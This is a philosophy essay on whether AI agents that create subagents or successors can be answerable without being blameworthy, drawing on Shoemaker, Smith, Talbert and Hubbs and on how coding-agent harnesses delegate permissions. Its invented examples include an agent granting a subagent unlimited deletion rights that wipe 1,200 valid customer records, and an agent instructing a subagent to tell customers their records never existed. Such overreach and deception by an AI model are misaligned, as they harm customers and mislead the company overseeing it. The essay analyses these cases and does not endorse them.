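# Whether an AI agent that cannot be blamed can still be answerable for the agents it creates

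## Three kinds of responsibility and how AI agents create other agents

Moral responsibility is a relation between an agent and something it has done that makes certain responses from other people appropriate, such as praise, blame or a demand for reasons. It requires more than causing something, since a faulty kettle can cause a fire without being morally responsible for it. Philosophers have long argued over whether young children, psychopaths and people under hypnosis meet the conditions for responsibility, and AI agents are now candidates too. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses actions and carries them out through other software, for example by searching files, running commands or changing database entries. Many AI agents can start other agents to do part of a task, and some help build the models that replace them.

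When an agent created in this way does damage, the people harmed will want to know why it was created and why it had the power to do what it did. Another AI agent may have made both decisions. Many people think it makes no sense to be angry with an AI agent. It is less clear whether it makes sense to demand reasons from one, and the answer depends on the kind of responsibility at issue.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

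In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, David Shoemaker (2011) argued that a full theory of moral responsibility has to explain three distinct conceptions of it. Gary Watson had already separated attributability from accountability in the 1990s. Shoemaker added answerability, and objected that T. M. Scanlon had conflated it with attributability and ignored the importance of accountability.

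Attributability is responsibility for what expresses an agent's character, that is, its lasting cares and commitments. Admiration and disdain are the typical responses.

Answerability is responsibility for what reflects an agent's judgment about reasons, so we can properly ask the agent, "Why did you do that rather than something else?" Shoemaker (2020), in *Responsibility*, pairs answerability with pride and regret, the feelings people have about decisions they think they got right or wrong.

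Accountability is responsibility that makes resentment, indignation or other angry blame fitting. It concerns how an agent took account of other people, and gratitude is its pleasant counterpart. (In offices and governments the word usually means reporting to an overseer. That is a different idea.)

An everyday case can involve all three kinds of responsibility. Anna promises to drive a friend to the airport. She leaves late because she wants to see the end of a film, then takes a road she knows is under repair, and the friend misses the flight. If Anna treats most of her promises this way, the lateness is attributable to her, and the friend may come to think less of her character. The friend may also ask why she took that road instead of the motorway. Anna weighed the two routes badly, so she is answerable for the choice and may well regret it. She is also accountable for putting the end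 of a film ahead of someone else's journey, and the friend may be angry with her for that.

One of these responses can be appropriate without another. If Anna had left in good time and simply misjudged the roadworks, "why that road?" would still be a good question, but her friend would have little to resent. Shoemaker thinks that each kind of responsibility depends on its own capacities and that none requires any other. Several philosophers disagree. The term "answerability" also varies in meaning. Angela Smith and Pamela Hieronymi use it for a broader view of responsibility than Shoemaker's, and Derk Pereboom uses it for a form of responsibility that sceptics about blame can more easily accept.

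### When a response is fitting

A response is fitting when its target merits it by having the features the response represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* uses fear as a simple example. Fear represents its object as dangerous, so it is fitting if the object is dangerous.

Resentment works in a similar way, though philosophers disagree about what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three proposals. Graham thinks resentment contains the thought that its target violated a moral requirement of respect. Strabbing thinks it contains the thought that the target showed too little good will and could have shown more. Rosen's version is the most demanding, because it includes the thought that the target deserves to suffer. The disagreement matters for AI because resentment can fit fewer agents if it contains more. On Rosen's account,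 a program that cannot suffer would presumably never be a fitting target.

Whether an emotion is useful is separate from whether it is fitting. Frightening children away from a safe shed might be useful, but their fear would still be mistaken. Likewise, a user who discovered that angry messages make an AI agent work more carefully would have a reason to send them, but no evidence that the agent merits anger. Shoemaker leans towards the view that angry blame needs only to be fitting, with no further showing that the target deserves it, and he concedes that most of his colleagues disagree.

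### Excuses and exemptions

Anna might have a justification for being late if she stopped to help at a crash. She might have an excuse if a lorry had just overturned and blocked a road she had every reason to expect would be clear. In both cases she is still someone people can blame, but they have found nothing to blame her for this time. Now suppose the friend missed the flight because Anna's two-year-old hid the car keys. The child needs no justification or excuse because he is exempt, meaning that he is not the kind of agent to which this form of responsibility applies.

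Watson supplied the terms "excuse" and "exemption" for a contrast in P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment", the starting point for most recent work on responsibility. Strawson held that people take an "objective attitude" towards exempt agents and see them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". He was writing about human beings with severe impairments, but developers literally train language models.

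The question about AI agents is how much an exemption would cover if none of them were ever a fitting target of resentment, whatever it did. An excuse in a particular case, such as having been given a corrupted file, raises no special puzzle. On Strawson's picture, the exemption seems to cover nearly everything, because people manage exempt agents instead of reasoning with them as they would with each other. Shoemaker's division allows an agent to be exempt from accountability but still answerable.

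### How one AI agent starts another

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, define an agent as a model plus a harness, which is all the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions and enforces limits. Coding agents, which write and repair software, show most clearly how this works because researchers can read their harnesses line by line. Barbaste and colleagues did so for eleven systems. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read thirteen open-source coding agents and found five in which an agent can explicitly start a subagent, each through a different mechanism. A subagent is a further agent that does part of the first agent's task, usually under its instructions and for a limited time. Rombaut worked alone from fixed snapshots of code that was changing quickly. Source code doesn't show how often anyone uses a feature, but it does show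 what a program permits, which is enough to establish who is able to decide what.

The model normally decides whether to start a subagent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each available subagent has a short description, which the model uses to decide when to delegate, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. A user can also ask for a subagent by name or block delegation entirely. OpenAI's Codex CLI gives the model more control. Rombaut found that its harness provides separate tools for starting a subagent, sending it more input, resuming it, waiting for it and closing it, and that the model decides both when to start a subagent and what task to give it. In OpenCode, an open-source system, the model picks from a set of specialist subagents whose powers the harness has already fixed. Aider, another open-source system, has no subagents, which Barbaste and colleagues describe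 as a deliberate choice.

An ordinary Claude Code subagent starts without the conversation that led to its creation, so it depends heavily on the instructions the creating agent writes for it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that these instructions state the exact question, the files and actions allowed, the form of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. It gives "Fix everything" as an example of a task never to delegate.

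The subagent also needs tools and permissions. A definition in Claude Code can list the tools a subagent may or may not use, name the model that runs it, cap its number of turns and set its permission mode. Only a name and a description are required. Anthropic explains that a subagent inherits all tools if its definition lists none, so an omission can give it broad powers. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* warns that when the parent runs in one of the more permissive modes, that mode overrides a stricter one in the subagent's definition. Anthropic's guidance for developers recommends limiting tools to reduce the risk of unintended actions, and gives the example of a document reviewer that can read and search files but cannot modify them.

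Once created, a subagent in Anthropic's developer kit runs in the background by default. It reports back with a summary, which Anthropic notes arrives in a later turn unless the creating agent's next action needs it. The creating agent will therefore learn of a mistake if the summary mentions it or if the agent checks the subagent's work. Google's Gemini CLI sets a deadline and gives a subagent one last turn to produce something when time runs out. OpenHands records each delegation, and therefore the subagent's creation, in the same log as every other action.

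Subagents can in some cases start subagents of their own. Codex CLI has a maximum depth, at which the harness switches off the tools for working with other agents. OpenClaw, an open-source system that reaches users over several messaging channels, allows more delegation. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* lists default limits of five levels of delegation and five active children per agent. An operator can raise the limit on children to twenty but cannot raise the depth limit.

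These differences affect responsibility because they determine which choices the creating agent could make. A Codex CLI model that starts a subagent decides whether to create it and what it should do. An OpenCode model chooses a specialist, but a developer chose that specialist's permissions, so the developer is the one who should explain why it has them.

Building a successor differs from starting a subagent. A successor is a model or agent that another agent helped build and that goes on working in that agent's place or after it. Its maker shapes it largely through training, by choosing examples and a measure of success, and leaves no brief that a reader could simply check against the result. A subagent's work ends with the task or session, but a successor may run for months in conditions its maker never considered. It need not report to its maker, which may no longer be running. People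 usually help build successors too, so the decisions are shared. Some cases fall in between. For example, Claude can write a subagent definition at a user's request, and later sessions can start the same subagent from the saved file.

### The customer-records example

In an invented example, a company tells an AI agent to remove the duplicates from 40,000 customer records. The agent starts three subagents and gives one of them unlimited deletion rights. That subagent deletes 1,200 valid records. The creating agent chose those rights itself, rather than taking them from a default or a person's settings, and it could have granted narrower ones. In a variant, the agent trains a smaller model to take over the job, and the deletion happens two weeks later.

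Someone at the company might put three questions to the creating agent.

It makes sense to ask an agent why it created a subagent, because it had an alternative. For file operations that follow a fixed rule, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends a script with no model. A script can find exact duplicates, but deciding whether "J. Smith" and "John Smith" at one address are the same customer takes some judgment, so a subagent might be justified for that task.

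Another question is why the agent set these terms for the subagent. It could have let the subagent mark records for deletion without deleting them, or capped the number the subagent could delete before someone checked. In the variant, the question is about the training examples and any tests the smaller model had to pass before it took over.

When the company asks the creating agent, "What do you say about what it did?", it is asking about another agent's act. The creating agent did not order the deletion of valid records and may have heard of it only through a summary or, in the variant, may not have heard of it at all. It is much less obvious that this question is about the creating agent's own judgment.

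One could take any of four positions on such cases. Those who follow Shoemaker can say that an agent can be answerable without being open to blame, so the company may properly ask why the agent granted unlimited deletion rights even if anger at the agent would be misplaced. A rival view draws on Angela Smith's argument that all moral responsibility is fundamentally answerability. It holds that whatever is answerable can also be blamed, so nobody can seriously ask the agent that question while ruling out resentment in advance. A third position treats answerability as a duty to give the people affected an account of what happened, and the creating agent could have this duty whether or not the deletion reflected its own judgment. Sceptics hold that AI agents cannot answer for anything, and would direct all three questions to the people who built and deployed the agent.

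## The view that an agent can be answerable without being open to blame

Shoemaker distinguished answerability from accountability by thinking about human beings. Several conditions of the distinction concern feelings that AI agents may not have, so anyone who applies it to AI agents has to check whether its conditions still hold.

### The 2011 article

In his 2011 article, Shoemaker described an answerable person as open to assessment for "the reasons one takes to justify one's actions". Other people can tell from her answers what she is aiming at and what she values. They may then think better or worse of her as a decision-maker, or change how they deal with her. Accountability, by contrast, applies when someone flouts the demands that define a relationship. Holding a person to account means sanctioning her, with anything from an expression of resentment to public shaming or physical harm.

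Shoemaker illustrated the difference with two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In *Anniversary*, Martha drops heavier hints each year about the present she wants, but George always brings her carnations, her least favourite flowers. Eventually she stops hinting and stops looking forward to the day. She is disappointed in George, but she doesn't resent him or want to punish him. In *Cheating*, she finds proof that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks Martha holds George answerable for the carnations, because he fell short of what she hoped for from the marriage, but accountable for the affairs, because he broke one of its minimal demands. Angela Smith disputes this reading of the stories.

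An AI agent might be only answerable on this version of the theory, because a company has no marriage or friendship with the agent that cleans its customer records, and it is unclear what would count as sanctioning that agent. But a company does make demands of its agents, and it can take away their permissions or shut them down. To explain why these measures aren't sanctions, one would probably have to say that the agent doesn't mind them. That is a claim about what the agent is like, and Shoemaker discusses which capacities matter in much more detail in his later book.

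### Quality of character, judgment and regard

Shoemaker's *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015) begins with people about whom most of us have mixed feelings. His summary of the book, *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins* (2018), gives the example of someone in the later stages of Alzheimer's disease who can no longer make good decisions about his future but is still kind. Earlier theories tended to treat such a person as either fully responsible or not responsible at all. Shoemaker thinks the mixed feelings are correct, because the person is responsible in some ways and not in others.

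Strawson held that feelings such as resentment and gratitude are responses to the quality of a person's will, roughly the good or ill will the person shows. Later philosophers disagreed about whether "will" meant character, judgment or regard for others. Shoemaker argues that people care about all three, and that each is tied to its own feelings and its own kind of responsibility.

| Kind of responsibility | What people assess | Typical feelings | What the agent must be capable of |
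|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Quality of character | Admiration and disdain | Lasting cares and commitments |
| Answerability | Quality of judgment | Pride and regret; in other people, approval and disapproval | Weighing the reasons for one option against the reasons for its alternatives |
| Accountability | Quality of regard | Gratitude and anger | Empathy |

Each of these feelings has a characteristic sensation, a way of presenting its object, and a tendency to act. Someone who admires a friend feels uplifted, sees the friend as admirable, and wants to be more like her. Someone who regrets a decision feels pain, sees the decision as poor, and is inclined to decide differently in future. Someone who is angry feels heat and aggression, sees someone as having committed a slight, and wants to confront them. Shoemaker distinguishes the feelings mainly by these tendencies. Regret leads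 people to change themselves, whereas anger leads them to demand something of someone else.

A person can be responsible for a single act in one sense but not in another. In a review of Shoemaker's *Responsibility from the Margins*, Talbert (2016) explains that a person can act on a whim that shows nothing about her character and still be answerable or accountable for it. This makes it somewhat easier to argue that an AI agent can be answerable. Shoemaker thinks of character partly as a set of emotional dispositions, and it would be hard to establish that a language model has any. A company that wants to know why an agent gave another agent unlimited deletion rights doesn't first need to settle whether it has such dispositions.

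### What answerability requires

Suppose the company asks its agent why it gave a subagent unlimited deletion rights, and the agent replies that its task was to remove duplicates. That is a reason for what it did, but it doesn't answer the question, because letting the subagent mark records for a later check would also have served the task. Shoemaker calls reasons for choosing one such option over another "instead of" reasons, and other philosophers call them contrastive reasons.

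A proper answer therefore compares the options. The agent might say that unlimited rights would finish the job sooner, that it expected few errors, and how much weight it gave to the risk of losing valid records. Its judgment was poor if it gave that risk too little weight. Without an alternative, there would be no basis for calling its judgment good or poor.

The agent must also be able to see the considerations on the other side as reasons, an ability Shoemaker calls normative competence. Having the relevant information is not enough. A script that deletes exact duplicates may have access to a customer's purchase history, but its rules don't let that history count in favour of keeping a record. It would be pointless to ask the script why it deleted the record instead of keeping it, though one could ask the programmer. It is disputed whether a language model can see considerations as reasons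 or only produces text about them.

Normative competence can be partial. An agent might be able to weigh speed against accuracy but be unable to see a customer's interest in her own records as a reason for anything. It would then be answerable for misjudging the error rate but not for ignoring the customer.

A person who regrets a decision looks back with longing at the option she didn't take. That makes sense only if she could have taken it, for reasons she was able to see at the time. Talbert therefore reads the book as implying that someone who cannot feel this sort of regret is not a proper target for other people's disapproval either. Shoemaker's own summary is less demanding, since it deems an agent eligible for regret and related feelings, including disapproval, disappointment and irritation, if the agent can evaluate the reasons against what it did. He doesn't add that the agent must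 be able to have these feelings itself.

### What accountability requires

A person shows poor regard when she fails to take someone else seriously. Shoemaker uses the word "slights" rather than "wrongs" because he thinks people can fittingly be angry about objectionable behaviour that isn't morally wrong. Regard is, at its core, closer to perception than to judgment, and it depends on empathy. Through cognitive empathy, a person comes to see facts about how things stand from someone else's point of view as possible reasons. Through emotional empathy, she comes to feel what the other person feels.

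Anger adds a further condition because angry people want the person who slighted them to take up their point of view and acknowledge what she did. Talbert reports that this demand is intelligible only if she can understand it and comply with it. You can make a psychopath aware that you are angry with him, but that isn't enough, because he must also be able to appreciate the emotional havoc he has caused.

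An AI agent that writes "I understand how much distress this caused you" may describe the customer's distress accurately without acknowledging it in the way the customer wants.

Whether an AI agent is exempt from blame depends heavily on the emotional side of empathy. In *Responsibility from the Margins*, another review that shares the book's title, Abelson says that someone is accountable if and only if she can recognise that other people have interests and that those interests are reasons that should play some role in how she acts. This condition doesn't mention shared feeling, so an AI agent that could see a customer's interests as a reason to limit deletion rights might well meet it. The agent would then be accountable as well as answerable, and anger at it could be fitting. Anyone who wants to call the agent answerable but exempt it from blame therefore has to maintain that accountability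 requires more than recognising other people's interests as reasons.

### The human cases

Shoemaker's evidence that someone can have one kind of responsibility without another is a set of claims about particular groups of people. He argues that autistic adults whom he calls high-functioning can be answerable without being accountable. In his description, some of them make good decisions once they have all the facts, but have great difficulty recognising facts that depend on reading other people. He concludes that anger at them is not fitting, though disapproval may be. This account is contested. Autistic people differ greatly from one another, and many reject the idea that they lack empathy. The example supports Shoemaker's theory only if he has described these people correctly.

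Shoemaker makes the opposite claim about many adults with mild intellectual disabilities. They may have trouble with evaluative judgment, so he thinks it less fitting to criticise them for judging badly. But they can empathise, and someone they have hurt may fittingly demand that they feel what they have done. He says this demand is a concrete appeal that doesn't rely on judgment.

Shoemaker argues that psychopaths are not accountable, because they lack the necessary empathy, but that others may fittingly feel disdain for their cruelty. It is less clear whether they are answerable. In his 2018 summary he counts them as answerable, "in different ways" from autistic people. Abelson says they are answerable to some degree. According to Talbert, however, the book describes them as seriously impaired in seeing other people's points of view as a source of reasons, and to the extent that they are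 impaired, they aren't open to disapproval even when they judge that others' interests don't matter. These accounts are compatible if how answerable psychopaths are depends on the decision. A psychopath who robs a bank may be answerable for picking a bad escape route, but hardly answerable for giving no weight to the cashier's fear.

Philosophers also disagree about how a lack of feeling affects a person's grasp of reasons. In *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, Finlay (2011) criticised Shoemaker's inference from psychopaths' emotional deficiency to their insensitivity to moral reasons, and from there to their lack of criminal responsibility. Finlay thinks that the emotional deficit, the insensitivity and the psychopaths' own moral judgments can each be understood in more than one way. He argues that once someone settles what they mean by these, Shoemaker's argument either equivocates or conflicts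 with the empirical evidence. The criticism bears on AI because a similar inference is tempting there, and the claim that an agent without feelings cannot be sensitive to moral reasons needs its own argument.

### The argument applied to AI agents

Shoemaker's cases are all human, but his theory suggests the following argument about AI agents:

1. An agent is answerable for a decision if the decision reflects its judgment about reasons and it can see the considerations against the decision as reasons.
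2. Some AI agents meet this condition when they create other agents.
3. An agent is accountable only if it has the empathy needed to take up what an angry person is trying to communicate.
4. These AI agents have no such empathy.
5. Therefore, these AI agents are answerable for creating other agents without being accountable for it.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it covers only the creating agent's own decisions, such as starting a subagent or choosing its permissions. It doesn't show that the creating agent is answerable for what the subagent then does.

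Abelson reports Shoemaker's argument that a person's history, even a terrible upbringing, can be useful evidence about what she is like now but doesn't itself determine the quality of her will. The same reasoning gives Shoemaker a reply to the objection that an AI agent only does what its developers trained it to do. A history of training wouldn't by itself exempt an agent that now weighs reasons badly. Shoemaker also largely leaves free will aside, which Abelson expects many philosophers to dislike. Shoemaker allows that free will may affect how severe a reaction someone deserves, but treats that as separate from whether she is responsible at all.

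The argument would be stronger if an AI agent closely resembled one of the people in Shoemaker's cases. He describes an adult with a mild intellectual disability as having empathy but trouble with judgment, which is nearly the opposite of what the argument needs. Some autistic adults, as he describes them, seem a better match because they have sound judgment but difficulty reading other people. But autistic adults have feelings, and they can regret a bad decision as painfully as anyone else. Their case is evidence that someone with a limited form of empathy can be answerable, but it isn't evidence about an agent that feels nothing.

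The psychopath is closer in that respect, because he may be able to describe another person's suffering without being moved by it. A language model can also describe suffering fluently, and most people assume that it feels nothing. But on Shoemaker's account, a psychopath has trouble treating other people's interests as reasons, whereas an AI agent might reliably limit a subagent's powers to protect customers. An AI agent may therefore behave more like the people Shoemaker considers answerable while lacking the feelings they all have. None of his human cases has that combination, so none can show that judgment without any feeling is enough.

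### Whether an agent that cannot feel regret can be answerable

The weakest step in the argument is its first premise, which makes answerability depend on judgment and access to reasons. If Talbert is right that an agent must also be able to feel regret, the premise is false. Regret in Shoemaker's sense is painful, so an AI agent without feelings can't have it. Its lack of feelings would then rule out answerability as well as accountability, which requires the emotional side of empathy.

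The best reply is that when we disapprove of a decision, we assess only the judgment behind it. *Response-Dependent Responsibility* (Shoemaker 2017) applies the test of fit to amusement as well as to blame. Disapproval presents a judgment as poor, so if the test also applies to disapproval, disapproving of the creating agent is fitting when the agent weighed the reasons badly, regardless of how it feels afterwards. Similarly, it would be fitting to be afraid for someone in danger even if he were incapable of fear himself.

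Anger differs from regret because an angry person demands acknowledgement, and it makes no sense to demand what someone cannot give. Whether anger makes sense therefore depends on the other party's capacities. Regret includes no such demand. A person who regrets a decision wants to change how she decides, and someone else can think her decision poor without asking her to feel anything. On this reply, being able to see the reasons for the other option explains why regret makes sense, but that ability doesn't depend on feeling regret.

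This reply seems right about what makes a judgment poor, but it is less clear that it preserves answerability as a kind of responsibility. People can assess things that aren't answerable. A meteorologist can think one forecasting program is worse than another without thinking it makes sense to ask the program to justify itself. A defender of the reply can say that the creating agent sees reasons for and against granting deletion rights, whereas the forecasting program doesn't see anything as a reason for or against a forecast. But this defense depends almost entirely on whether AI agents really have normative competence, because the reply has given up the feeling that would otherwise have distinguished an answerable agent from a tool that performs badly.

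The reply also faces a difficulty from within Shoemaker's theory. He thinks something is funny because it merits amusement, not because it has an independent property that amusement detects. Incongruity, for example, makes a joke funny when human sensibilities are built to respond to that type of thing with amusement. He defends a parallel account of blame. If disapproval works the same way, one can't infer from the word "judgment" alone that a judgment made without feeling counts. People developed their habits of disapproval among other people, nearly all of whom could regret their mistakes. Those habits may be a response to poor judgment wherever it occurs, or only to poor judgment in someone who can be sorry about it. Shoemaker thinks disagreements about which properties make something funny may be impossible to resolve, and this one could be similar.

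A compromise would be to keep the part of regret that an AI agent could have, which is the inclination to change how it makes decisions. Suppose the creating agent learns of the 1,200 deleted records, works out that it gave too little weight to the danger, and saves an instruction never to grant unlimited deletion rights again. It has then done much of what a regretful person would do, whether or not it felt any pain. This wouldn't cover every AI agent, because one whose session has ended may never learn of the deletion. If a developer responds by changing the default permissions, the developer, rather than the agent, has changed how permissions are granted. The compromise also falls short of regret as Shoemaker defines it. Still, it lets the company look for more than a poor decision, without anyone having to establish that the agent has feelings.

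### Tigard on holding machines responsible

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, had already applied theories like Shoemaker's to machines. He proposes that people can hold AI systems themselves responsible in some ways. His proposal responds to the worry about a "responsibility gap", in which an AI system causes harm and no person seems to be the right one to hold responsible. The gap seems to force a choice between limiting the use of such systems and rapidly rewriting moral and legal norms, and Tigard offers his proposal as an alternative. He draws on Watson and Shoemaker, including Shoemaker's idea of "instead of" reasons.

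Tigard concentrates on how people hold others responsible, rather than expanding the idea of agency to include machines. He looks for general mechanisms that would work on very different kinds of things, and considers how sanctions might serve as one. He warns that sanctions are less likely to succeed with an AI system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence. He also admits that the resulting responsibility will differ from the robust kinds that people ascribe to each other.

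That admission limits how far his proposal supports the argument about answerability. Even if questioning its agents led a company to improve their permissions, that wouldn't show that the agents merited disapproval when they chose badly. Shoemaker also explains responsibility through people's responses, but he denies that something merits a response just because people typically respond that way. He points out that we can sensibly say a comedian isn't funny, however many people laugh at him. Similarly, an AI agent isn't answerable just because many users are irritated with it. Tigard's work supports the practical claim that people can treat AI agents as responsible in some ways and not others, which is weaker than the claim that the agents are responsible in those ways.

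### Talbert's objection

Even if an AI agent can be answerable without feelings, it might still be open to some form of blame. Talbert accepts that anger of the kind Shoemaker describes is out of place with psychopaths, because it aims at a moral acknowledgement they cannot give. But he suspects that another kind of anger, or at least an aspect of anger, has no such aim. It might arise merely because another intelligent being has treated us with unjustifiable cruelty, whether or not we could have a moral conversation with it. Talbert thinks this anger should count as blame because it is a response to a moral failing.

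Talbert's examples are people deeply committed to terrible moral outlooks, such as a Mafioso, a torturer or a slave-owner. Anger at them seems fitting even when they will almost certainly not listen. Shoemaker could answer that a Mafioso who isn't a psychopath still has a dormant capacity for empathy, so communication remains possible in principle. Talbert replies that if the person who blames him doesn't expect a conversation, seeking one may not be essential to her anger. We can also be angry with the dead, who will never acknowledge anything.

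This makes little difference in the customer-records example, because the agent that granted unlimited deletion rights was careless with other people's data but not cruel to anyone. Now suppose an agent starts a subagent and instructs it to tell customers that their records never existed, because this is the quickest way to close their refund requests. If Talbert is right, the customers' fury would be fitting even if they didn't believe the agent could appreciate what it had done to them. They would only have to believe that it was an intelligent being that had treated them with unjustifiable cruelty. Someone who says that AI agents are answerable but not open to blame would then have to restrict the claim to the kind of anger that demands acknowledgement.

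The objection is weaker for AI agents than for people. The Mafioso may still have the capacity for empathy that Shoemaker's account requires, and the dead may have had it when they acted. Anger at them could be fitting because they could have regarded others properly and didn't. An AI agent may never have had that capacity. That would make it more like the psychopath, and it is harder to say that such an agent has failed at something. Talbert suspects that we can make sense of the second kind of anger in the psychopath's case, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is fitting.

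## The view that whatever is answerable can also be blamed

Talbert's objection concerned one kind of anger. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability: In Defense of a Unified Account* (2012), a reply to Shoemaker's 2011 article, Angela Smith objected to his whole division of moral responsibility into kinds. She argued that answerability is the only kind. If she is right, an AI agent that is answerable for creating another agent cannot be exempt from blame for it.

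### Smith's unified account

Smith holds that an agent is responsible for something if and only if it is rationally connected to her evaluative judgments, meaning her judgments about what counts in favour of what. If she is responsible for it, she is open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. She must have had reasons that others can reasonably expect her to defend, even if she never thought about them or has forgotten them, and even if nobody is in a position to demand a justification. It makes no sense to ask her to justify her height or her heartbeat, because a question like "Why are you so short?" can only be about causes.

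The condition covers deliberate acts, unintentional omissions, attitudes and what a person notices, because all of these can show how she weighs reasons. For example, an AI agent might leave out the line that limits a subagent's tools. If the omission reflected how little weight the agent gave to the risk, the agent would be responsible for it on Smith's view.

According to Smith, moral criticism always contains a demand that the person justify herself, even if the critic doesn't phrase it as a question. That is why criticism makes sense only for things that reflect someone's judgments. A person can be answerable for something without having done wrong, since whether she did wrong depends on whether she violated a moral norm.

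Smith must still explain Shoemaker's other two kinds of responsibility. She thinks accountability is just answerability in cases where someone has violated a specific obligation to another person, and she denies that attributability is a form of responsibility. Suppose Joe doesn't visit Bill in hospital and people call him a coward. When they learn that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, they take the word back. The disorder explains much of Joe's behavior, but he isn't answerable for it, and Smith concludes that words like "coward" presuppose answerability. By the same reasoning, a company that calls its AI agent reckless either takes the agent to be answerable or is speaking loosely, as people do when they call a printer temperamental.

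### The carnations and the affairs

Shoemaker used *Anniversary* and *Cheating* to argue that Martha holds George responsible in two different ways. Smith agrees that Martha should react very differently to the carnations and to the affairs. But she thinks George is simply answerable in both cases, because his conduct in each reflects his evaluative judgments. Giving the same unwelcome flowers every year shows that he attaches little importance to what his wife likes, or to the occasion. Having several affairs shows that he flouts the most basic demands of the marriage. Smith thinks Martha's much harsher reaction to the affairs can be explained entirely by their being a much more serious failing.

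Smith then changes the first story so that Martha loses patience. Martha either starts giving George the same tiepin every year to see how he likes it, or bursts out resentfully that she has never liked carnations. Shoemaker might say that Martha is now holding George accountable. But only her reaction has changed, while George, his conduct and their marriage are the same as before. Smith asks why Martha's reaction should determine which kind of responsibility George bears.

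On Smith's view, disappointment, resentment, indignation and open reproach lie on a single continuum, and all presuppose answerability. How severe a response should be depends on how serious the failing was, the relationship between the people involved, and perhaps whether the critic is in a position to complain. Smith follows Scanlon in calling these matters "the ethics of blame", and she distinguishes them from the conditions for being responsible.

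### The consequence for AI agents

Smith doesn't discuss AI in her article, but her view applies easily to the customer-records example. Suppose the creating agent granted unlimited deletion rights because it judged that saving a few minutes mattered more than the customers' records. If that judgment violated a moral norm, the agent is open to moral criticism for it. It is also open to resentment, because on Smith's view resentment requires no further capacity.

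The view also implies that if no AI agent could ever be a proper target of any of these responses, no AI agent is answerable. Asking one why it granted the rights would then be like asking someone why she is short.

Smith's view can support opposite conclusions about AI agents. People who are sure that it makes sense to ask an agent for its reasons should conclude that AI agents are open to blame. But if they are instead sure that blaming software is absurd, they should conclude that asking it for reasons makes no sense either, which is roughly what sceptics about AI responsibility believe.

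Smith's view excludes only an agent that is answerable but not the kind of thing anyone could blame. It allows an agent to be answerable for a bad decision that violates no moral norm. An agent that starts three subagents where one would have done has wasted some computing time, which opens it to rational criticism but hardly to moral criticism. An agent can also be answerable when others have reason to hold back from blaming it. A company that told its agent to finish within the hour, and set no limits on what it could delegate, is in a poor position to resent the result. Everyone might even agree, for good practical reasons, never to be angry with AI agents, and the agents could still be answerable.

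### The pluralist's reply

Someone who accepts several kinds of responsibility can reply that George is the wrong person to test. He is an ordinary adult who can both weigh reasons and empathise, so he is eligible for both disappointment and resentment, whichever Martha feels. Changing her reaction therefore cannot show whether the two responses depend on different capacities. Testing that requires considering someone who has one capacity but lacks the other, as Shoemaker did in his 2015 book. Smith wrote three years earlier, against a version of Shoemaker's theory that defined accountability partly by liability to sanctions.

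Smith also concedes a point that helps the pluralist. If being responsible meant being a legitimate target of eternal damnation, she allows, the conditions for responsibility would almost certainly be much stricter. She therefore accepts that a response can have its own conditions, and the disagreement is about whether resentment does. Shoemaker thinks it does, because an angry person demands an acknowledgement that requires empathy. Smith's continuum describes how these responses are connected among people, nearly all of whom can both judge and feel, so it is weaker evidence about an agent that can judge but cannot feel.

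Rudy-Hiller, in *It's (almost) all about desert*, traces many disputes of this sort to a disagreement over whether moral responsibility is about deserved suffering. Theorists who think it is tend to look for the one kind of responsibility that could justify harming a wrongdoer. The others are studying nearly all the ways people respond to each other, and Rudy-Hiller thinks it would be astonishing if all those responses depended on the same conditions. He expects a debate between Smith and Shoemaker to continue, but thinks it should be less bitter once both see that neither is trying to justify punishment.

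How far Smith and Shoemaker disagree about AI agents depends on what "blame" means. If it means moral criticism, Smith's claim is easy to accept. Shoemaker allows people to disapprove of an answerable agent's judgment, and when the judgment gave too little weight to a customer's interests, that disapproval is hard to distinguish from moral criticism. If "blame" means resentment, they do disagree, and who is right depends on whether resentment requires its target to have empathy. If it means treating someone as deserving to suffer, answerability alone wouldn't make an agent blameworthy on either view.

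This supports part of Smith's view. Someone who says that an AI agent is answerable but not open to blame can only mean that it isn't open to angry blame. If the agent really weighed the reasons and ignored an important one, people can call its decision careless and mean it. But this doesn't show that resenting the agent would be fitting, and neither does anything in *Anniversary* or *Cheating*.

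### Being answerable without having an answer

An AI agent may have no reason to give when asked why it granted unlimited deletion rights. Shoemaker's 2011 article suggests that the agent would then not be answerable, because he thinks it is pointless to demand a justification from someone who cannot give one. One of his examples is a serial killer's mother who judges her son worthless but still cares about him. She has no justification for caring, so Shoemaker thinks the care is attributable to her but she isn't answerable for it.

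In *Answerability without Answers*, Hubbs (2013) defends Smith's approach against this argument. He draws on G. E. M. Anscombe's work on the question "Why?", which people sometimes ask to get information and sometimes to get the other person to defend or disavow what she did. A petty thief who says "I just felt like it" has given no justification, but he hasn't rejected the question either, because he knows he was stealing. He is answerable in the sense that he is "responsible for defending or disavowing" the theft, and since he can't defend it, he should disavow it.

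What counts as disavowal depends on the case. Someone can give up an intention or stop an act that is under way. She can't undo a finished act, but she can admit that it was unjustified. Hubbs thinks the serial killer's mother can likewise admit that her care is unjustified, even if she can't stop caring, and that this is enough to make her answerable for it.

A creating agent could disavow its decision in the same ways. While the subagent is running, the creating agent could shut it down or withdraw its deletion rights. Once the records are gone, the creating agent could only admit that it should not have granted those rights. On Hubbs's account, the company can treat the agent as answerable without first finding a stored reason.

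The agent might also have grounds to reject the question. Anscombe imagined a man who pumps water into a house without knowing that someone has poisoned the water. If we ask why he is pumping poison, he can say that he didn't know, though we might still ask him to justify his ignorance. Similarly, suppose an agent left the list of tools out of a Claude Code subagent definition, not knowing that the subagent would then inherit all the agent's tools. The agent could say that it never decided to grant deletion rights, and the company would then have to ask why the agent didn't check.

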